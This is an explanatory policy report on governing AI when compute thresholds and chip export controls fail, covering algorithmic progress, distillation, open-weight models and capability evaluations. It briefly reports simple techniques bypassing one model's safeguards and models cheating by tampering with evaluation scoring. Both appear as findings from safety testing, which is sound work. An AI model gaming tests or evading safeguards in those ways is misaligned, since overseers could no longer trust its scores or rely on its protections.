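# Governing AI when compute controls fail: platform enforcement, liability, insurance and capability evaluations

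## What is a compute chokepoint, and what do governments use it for?

"Compute" means the computing power that a developer uses to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The most capable models need a lot of it, and it comes from specialised chips that few companies can design or manufacture. A compute chokepoint is a point in the supply of these chips, or of the computing services built on them, where a few firms or states can monitor or refuse access. Since 2022 governments have based much of their AI policy on compute. The European Union and three American states use the amount of compute to decide which developers have extra legal duties, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to keep AI capability out of China. Both practices assume that nobody can build a dangerous model without a lot of compute. Where that assumption is wrong, the controls don't work and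 governments need other ways to achieve the same aims.

### How developers make a model and how people use it

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. Developers set these numbers by training the model on text, which is split into small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and software measures the error (the "loss") and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The long first run over trillions of tokens is called pre-training. Shorter rounds follow, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good answers. Inference means running the finished model, as when a user asks a question and chips compute the reply.

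Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The total number of FLOP is different from a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled.

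Many developers rent some or all of their chips from cloud providers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run large data centres and sell computing time. Users reach most leading models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. The developer keeps the model's weights, the parameters learned in training, and can log requests, limit them or close an account. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run it on suitable hardware, and the developer cannot take those copies back.

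### Why compute attracted regulators

Compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, according to the policy literature summarized in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and hard to detect.

Detection is possible because a large training run needs a physical site, often with tens of thousands of chips, and a lot of electricity. Utilities already meter the power, cloud providers keep billing records, and infrared imaging can pick up the heat of an undeclared data centre. But power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often such detection raises a false alarm. Exclusion is possible because chips are physical goods that a seller can decline to ship. Operations can also be counted, so a legislature can write a specific number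 into a statute.

Ansari points out that the EU and US rules relied on compute figures that developers themselves reported, and that there was no independent technical way to check whether a figure was right or whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

### Compute as a measure

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The first to take effect was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the EU had adopted its AI Act, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and California's governor had vetoed a bill that used the 10²⁶ figure. A second California bill, SB 53, later used the same figure, followed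 by New York and Illinois.

| Law | Compute threshold | Company-size test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None in the compute presumption | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force; first yearly review of the definitions due by 1 January 2027 |
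| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same $500 million tier | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same $500 million tier | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with yearly audits from 2028 |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission and may contest the presumption when it does so. Unless the Commission accepts the objection, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine which models count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers typically use about that much compute to train a model of one billion parameters on a large dataset. The EU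 amended the AI Act in May 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold remains, but the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

California uses training compute to decide which developers its law covers and revenue to decide how much they must do. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer whose corporate group earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a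 single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

Some descriptions of New York's RAISE Act are out of date. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still describes New York's law as having a threshold of more than $100 million in compute costs. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such test. It repealed the earlier text and adopted California's definitions almost word for word. California's choices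 therefore matter well beyond the state, and *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), lists which companies the law should cover among the questions that implementation has to settle.

### Estimating the training compute of a model

For a language model a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, from two numbers in its own plans:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

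The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a single training step. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, so another four. (In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

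The Commission's 2025 guidelines give an example, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces: a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP,

which is the Commission's own figure. The model would need about 130 times as much compute to reach the EU's systemic-risk line and about 1,300 times as much to reach the American one. Now enlarge it to 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The result is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the European threshold and a little more than a third of the way to the American one. The same model would be presumed to carry systemic risk in Brussels and would fall outside the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

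Someone who doesn't know a model's parameter count or number of training tokens can estimate its training compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, such as 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $7 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP $70 million. These estimates assume what they call an optimistic rental price for newer chips and exclude staff and earlier experiments.

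Laws and researchers disagree about which computing to include in the total. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the computing used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, and the preamble to the EU AI Act also points to a cumulative total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute in the models they knew of, and downstream companies fine-tune so often that re-measuring each version would be a heavy burden. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A large gain in capability may therefore add almost nothing to the total under either method.

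### The case for a threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the two are linked by a chain of imperfect correlations: more compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. They therefore argue that a crude measure that is easy to apply should trigger light or reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. A more exact measure, such as a test of dangerous capabilities, should determine expensive and lasting duties, such as which safeguards the developer must keep in place. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly uses a platform's size to help regulators decide where to look, although size does not prove harm. It requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

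Governments filter by compute before testing capability mainly because of timing. A regulator that wants a developer to guard a model against theft during training needs to know beforehand that the model is in scope, and a test of the finished model comes too late. Compute is also hard to game. With a given method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, but it might be able to lower its score on a particular benchmark while leaving the model nearly as capable. A cloud provider can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. And since compute costs money, the filter spares universities and small firms. SB 53 includes several of these advantages in the criteria for its yearly review, in which California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and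 whether outsiders can verify it.

Pistillo and colleagues, writing largely from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, took the same position. They called the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and wanted a mechanism for updating it. Lennart Heim is an author of both papers, so their agreement counts for less than it would if the papers were independent. Pistillo and colleagues add that even where no statute sets a threshold, a court might treat high training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable.

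The argument is modest and, on its own terms, persuasive. Its weakness is that a dangerous model below the threshold may never reach the second test, however good that test is. This is a more serious error than flagging a harmless model, which only means some paperwork and testing for the developer. Heim and Koessler accepted that some low-compute models could present significant risks, and that better algorithms would keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but later evidence has cast doubt on this.

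### Compute as a lever

Unlike a threshold, which leaves the developer free to build the model, export controls aim to stop certain developers from building it. In October 2022, and again in October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, which the rules define by their performance. The rules also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips.

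The leverage comes from concentration at several stages. A country that cannot buy the chips might try to make them, but it cannot buy the necessary machines either. Ansari quotes the governance researcher Haydn Belfield, who saw in the controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced chips. Nuclear non-proliferation, however, has inspectors. The chip controls assume that someone can tell who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a dealer in a third country passes it on, and stop a restricted buyer from renting the same chips through the cloud or combining many weaker ones. Ansari judges that they provide none of these abilities themselves, and that the concentration of chip manufacturing that makes the controls workable is declining.

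Compute thresholds and export controls can fail separately. A threshold misses a dangerous model that was trained with little compute, even if every chip is accounted for. Export controls fail when a restricted buyer smuggles in chips or gets them from a domestic factory, even if compute still predicts capability. Thresholds also depend on developers obeying the law and reporting honestly, while export controls are meant for those the controlling state does not trust. A replacement for one may therefore not work for the other.

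### The work that other mechanisms would take over

Governments use compute thresholds to identify potentially dangerous models and chip controls to prevent some developers from making them. Neither compensates people who are harmed or gives developers much reason to take more care than the rules require. Compensation and incentives for care matter more as identification and prevention weaken, because a greater number of dangerous models then come into use unexamined.

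Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, would take over identification from compute controls. Intermediaries would take over prevention. These are the firms between a developer and its users, such as cloud providers, app stores, model hosts and payment companies, and they can refuse service where a state can no longer withhold chips. Cloud providers are themselves a compute chokepoint, so this substitute is only partly independent of what it replaces. Liability would deter developers that expect to pay for the harm they cause. Insurance would help to compensate victims when a developer has too little money of its own, and insurers that charge risky developers more may also deter harm.

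## How do compute controls fail, and how far have they failed?

Compute controls can fail in three ways. Training compute can stop predicting what a model can do, so a threshold picks out the wrong models. Developers under export controls can obtain enough chips anyway. And someone can publish the weights of a capable model, after which controls on training no longer limit who uses it. As of December 2026, there is good evidence that thresholds miss capable models and that the weights of capable models spread, but much less evidence on whether developers under export controls can obtain enough chips.

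### The same capability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations. Better network designs, training procedures and data all contribute, and researchers usually call the combined effect algorithmic progress. They measure it as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of this factor from 3 to 60.

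If the yearly factor is r, the time in years that a tenfold fall takes is

t = log 10 ÷ log r.

At r = 3, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the American threshold, would need only 10²⁵, the European threshold, in about 2.1 years, by early 2029. At r = 60, the same fall would take about seven months, ending by the summer of 2027. After a second interval of the same length, the capability would need 10²⁴ FLOP, well below both thresholds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a hardware example of the low rate, in which a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

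The ends of Barnett's range measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and covers only pre-training. The figure of 60 comes from Barnett's own institute, MIRI, whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, the analysis fits a line through each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A subjectively weighted average of the slopes gives 60, but the median slope gives 16. The post's forecast for the following year was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

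Most other estimates are lower than 60. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about 10 by direct comparison of models, with single results from 2 to 400, and calls the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and their training, published an essay this year whose author guesses 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. According to the essay, the data are weak because developers often don't publish their training compute, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and many of the fitted lines run through only a handful of models.

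Any fixed compute threshold that a legislator adopts goes out of date within a few years, wherever in the range the true figure lies. Even at a factor of 2 a year, the tenfold fall takes only 3.3 years.

It is less clear who benefits from the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of training data. Both pay off more at larger scale. According to Epoch AI's essay, one of the paper's comparisons found a modern transformer 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, developers with little compute gain less from better algorithms than developers with a lot, which is a point in favour of compute controls. But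 the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10²³. It also leaves out post-training and better data, and the Epoch AI essay suggests that better data explains much of the recent progress.

The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year, while more capable models also fall below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

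### Capability that the FLOP count misses

A joint essay by writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind accepts that legislators could address algorithmic progress in pre-training by revising the compute threshold from time to time. But it argues that revision will probably not be enough, because developers now use compute in new ways. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute. Developers now get much of a model's capability from later stages and from other models.

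One of these stages is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of very hard science questions, and OpenAI's o1, which the essay assumes was built on GPT-4o, scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The writers guess that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A threshold on total training compute includes this work, but it counts each operation the same as one in pre-training, even though an operation in reasoning training may add far more capability.

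This year's *GLM-5.3*, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a clearer example. Z.ai states on the model's page that it has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Z.ai writes that this ability developed faster than it had expected.

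Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, to copy some of its abilities at lower cost. A developer that owns the teacher can use the teacher's internal scores for every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. An outsider can collect the teacher's written answers through an API and train on those. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed about 3% of the training compute. The total compute behind such a student includes its own training, the teacher's training and generating the teacher's outputs. Most rules count only the student's own training, according to the joint essay, although the EU also counts the generation of synthetic data.

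Distillation weakens export controls as well as thresholds, since a developer that cannot buy chips can still benefit from a competitor's. Anthropic and the White House have accused Chinese developers of distilling competitors' models, which model companies can try to detect and block. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 stated that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replied a day later in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of GLM-5.1. One model in one field is enough to show that exceptions exist, but it is little evidence of how common they are.

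Other gains come after training. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these non-model gains and describe three main kinds.

Inference gain comes from letting a model compute for longer or try many times. With one such technique, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model matched o3-mini, a much stronger OpenAI reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that these gains level off, so a model like GPT-4 could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. The paper also considers adding inference to the threshold, but finds this seriously difficult because the total would then depend on what each user does with the model.

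Systems gain comes from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up the work and returns results to it. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own complex scaffolding around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Scaffolding costs little compared with pre-training, and once someone knows how to build it well, others can copy it.

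Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data, undisclosed software vulnerabilities or data on dangerous pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data helped as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute. They also admit that secrecy makes this gain very hard to estimate, and few organisations hold such assets.

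Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if regulators moved some duties from model developers to the companies that build on their models. But the authors want these companies to have duties in addition to those on developers, and their examples do not depend on the policy they recommend. No method of counting training compute captures these gains.

### Hooker's critique and the defence of thresholds

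Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, set out the best-known objection to compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. She called the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", as Ansari quotes her, and expected fixed thresholds to fail. Cohere, the AI company behind the group, summarises the case in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Data quality, model design and later optimisation all affect capability, and risk also depends on where and how people use a model. A threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, and it may draw attention away from harm that smaller models already do.

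Some of Cohere's evidence was weak. It noted that Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, but this compares only the models' parameter counts. Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, so a small model can use a lot of compute. Cohere also thought it unlikely that any existing model met the thresholds, whereas Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 passed the European threshold in 2023.

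Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the most capable models still need the most compute. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that new dangerous abilities, such as real help with building a bioweapon, are likely to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. The joint essay from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind criticizes FLOP counts, but it also predicts that frontier capabilities will keep arising where developers spend the most compute.

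They add that governments can update thresholds, for example by raising them if models at a given level turn out to be harmless. If developers shift to reinforcement learning or inference, the law can count that compute too, or it can cover any model about as capable as those above the threshold. Transformer's essay concedes that this last provision is "a bit of a fudge". Heim and Koessler favour more research on "effective compute", which multiplies operations by the gain in efficiency, so that an operation in a 2026 training run counts for more than one in 2023.

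Heim and Koessler argue that compute can serve as a crude first test because a filter need not be exact, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes the same view. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that until public agencies can evaluate models well, compute and cost "may be the only tenable proxy available". Transformer's essay warns that testing every new model for dangerous abilities instead would crush start-ups, and that the number of users, another possible measure, is known only after release, when it may be too late. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because regulators can use both.

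Epoch AI publishes data that can help show how well this defence fits current models. The data include estimates of training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
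| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

On these figures, the European threshold covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that scores 22 points higher and was trained with less than a third as much compute. Kimi K2.5 also scores about the same as Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 86 times as much compute. Even GPT-5 falls below the American threshold.

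The margins of error on the last four scores overlap, so their order means little, and benchmark scores may overstate some models' abilities. Epoch AI's compute totals also leave out the generation of synthetic data, which the EU counts. Kimi K2.5 would need only 1.7 times as much compute to cross the European threshold, so including synthetic data could put it over. Errors of that size could not explain the gap between GPT-4 and the newer models.

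The evidence better supports the defenders' claim about the frontier itself. In May 2026 closed models had the highest scores on the index, with GPT-5.5 at 158 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, at 152. But Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for GPT-5.5 or its closest rivals, so outsiders cannot confirm that the best models also used the most compute. Thresholds may still be a reasonable way to find the next model with unprecedented abilities, but they have already missed some models with the abilities that the frontier had a year earlier. If those abilities are dangerous, it hardly matters that another model had them first. Transformer's essay explicitly sets aside what to do when such abilities reach smaller models.

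Lowering the threshold would not fully solve this. A threshold of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cover both Chinese models in the table, but also weaker ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and regulators would have to keep lowering it. A lower threshold also covers more small developers, and sparing them was one of the main reasons for having a threshold.

### Chips for developers under export controls

A developer that cannot legally buy advanced chips may smuggle them in, buy them from a domestic factory or rent them in another country. Renting depends on what cloud providers check. Barnett describes smuggling as a continuing trend and is particularly concerned about it because smuggled chips may not appear in the financial and supply-chain records that investigators would use to find them. Barnett does not say how many chips have been smuggled. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively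 few large data centres, and most AI chips are in the United States, but a small share of the world's chips could be enough for one large secret training run.

Domestic production looks like a slower threat. High-end chipmaking is still concentrated, though Ansari sees that concentration declining, and Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Pukar Hamal, the head of an American security company, says in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China still lacks "bleeding-edge chips", but this is one executive's opinion, not evidence of how many chips Chinese factories produce.

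Good Chinese models may not need many restricted chips, so their existence doesn't prove that the export controls leak. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems. At Heim and Koessler's figure of 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per week for an A100 at full speed, training Kimi K2.5 would take about 30,500 chip-weeks, or roughly 3,000 chips for ten weeks, and perhaps two or three times as many in practice. A large company could have bought that many before the controls began. Export controls can therefore lose much of their effect without any smuggling, because a capable model needs less compute. The controls may also be one reason Chinese models still trail the best American ones.

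Distributed training could make chips harder to find. In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange updates after every step, so they have to be close together and linked by very fast connections. Newer methods, including a family called DiLoCo, need far less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Someone could then spread a large run over many clusters, each too small to attract attention. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish such methods, but describes a dangerous model trained this way as a future possibility. The technique does not reduce the total compute needed, so a developer still has to get the chips.

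Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though Barnett expects that a competent adversary might evade the traffic monitoring. According to Transformer's essay, a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to its government about it. That is plausible for a company in California, but export controls concern developers that don't have to report to the American government.

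Efforts to deny access to chips have therefore failed only partially, at most. Chips are being smuggled, but it is uncertain how many. Large-scale domestic production of the best chips and secret frontier training across many sites are still only prospects.

### Capable models with public weights

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Users who download the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. The value of controls on training therefore depends on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

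*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent estimate. Raschka measures how far an open-weight model is behind by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers of closed models may have had equally good models before releasing them, in which case the true gap is longer.

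Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months on its index between January and May 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks AI agents can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, intentionally or not, so the private-benchmark figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar tasks.

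For regulators worried about cyberattacks, direct tests of cyber ability are more useful than an average over many subjects. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the model, released in June, was about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 slightly further back on Epoch AI's cyber index.

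These averages can hide large differences at the top. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the two institutes ran in July. In 41 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in the software that powers Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

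Part of that difference soon disappeared. In April 2026, Anthropic initially gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months later GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The authors work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the contrast, though Z.ai itself advertises the model's progress in exploitation.

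Compute controls have thus already failed to stop the spread of weights for models with abilities that the frontier had roughly three to ten months ago, depending on the test. Training controls can still delay the next advance and give defenders those months to prepare. A model that could cause a catastrophe has not yet been released. Barnett considers such a release almost impossible to reverse, because governments would then have to find and monitor even the small clusters that could run the model.

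## Can an AI model's capability be measured without counting compute?

Yes, this is possible for many of the abilities that worry governments. In a capability evaluation, testers give a finished model a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and see whether it succeeds. They don't need to know how much compute the developer used, so evaluations can catch models that a compute threshold misses, such as a distilled model or one that became much better at hacking in post-training. Evaluations work best for programming and hacking, where software can check the result. They work less well for biology and open-ended work, and they rarely prove that a model cannot do something.

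### The steps of an evaluation

Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause what harm and how. For example, a criminal with little training might use an AI model to break into a company and encrypt its files. The threat model determines which abilities to test and how much money, time and expertise to assume the criminal has.

Next they choose tasks that stand in for parts of the real harm, such as finding a flaw in a program or moving from one computer to another, because the harm itself is usually illegal or too dangerous to try. The solutions must not be public, because a model that learned them in training would score well from memory.

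A success rate of 40% means little without knowing how people do on the same tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the model and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average.

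Elicitation means using prompts, tools and computing time to bring out a model's full ability. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, picks suitable scaffolding and fixes failures unrelated to ability. The main test uses a separate, larger set of tasks. The model gets six independent runs at each task, about 1,000 in all, with a limit on tokens and time. In theory this takes a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least one or two weeks, partly because the software that runs the tasks breaks down.

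Scoring is simple if a program can check the answer, but a model may cheat, for example by tampering with that program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs before the scores become final.

The last and hardest step is to get from a test score to an estimate of risk. When a model completes a task in a test, the harm it could cause still depends on the defences it would meet, the materials an attacker would need, and whether the attacker could have managed without AI. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 systems, including their abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The UK government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the findings come from controlled tests and are not an assessment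 of real-world risk.

### Dangerous knowledge and help for people

The cheapest way to evaluate a model is to give it an exam. Experts write questions about a dangerous subject, such as "Why might this laboratory procedure with a virus fail?", and testers compare the model's score with that of specialists. Testers can repeat the exam on every new model. But a model that passes may still be of little use to a beginner, who may not know what to ask, may misunderstand the answer or lack the manual skill to follow it. The same information may also be easy to find without AI. A high score is therefore weak evidence of danger on its own, but it is a reason to test further.

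A human uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups and set both the same task. One group gets the model, and the other gets only ordinary resources such as a search engine. The difference in their results is the uplift. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be similar on average.

METR piloted a version of this for AI research in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI model, the trial measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not how much either helps compared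 with no AI. A regulator worried about bioweapons would need a comparison group without AI.

Such a trial also needs many people. Suppose that 20% of beginners complete a laboratory task without the model and 40% with it. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points. A true doubling of the success rate would then be only 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 100 people in each group it would be 3.2, which chance would rarely produce. Recruiting and supervising 200 beginners in a laboratory takes so long that developers may have released better models before the results are ready.

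### Simulated company networks

Hacking is easier to test realistically, because testers can build the target. A cyber range is a simulated network of computers on which a model tries to carry out a whole attack. Experts planted a chain of weaknesses in AISI's earlier ranges for the model to find. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

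AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

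| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
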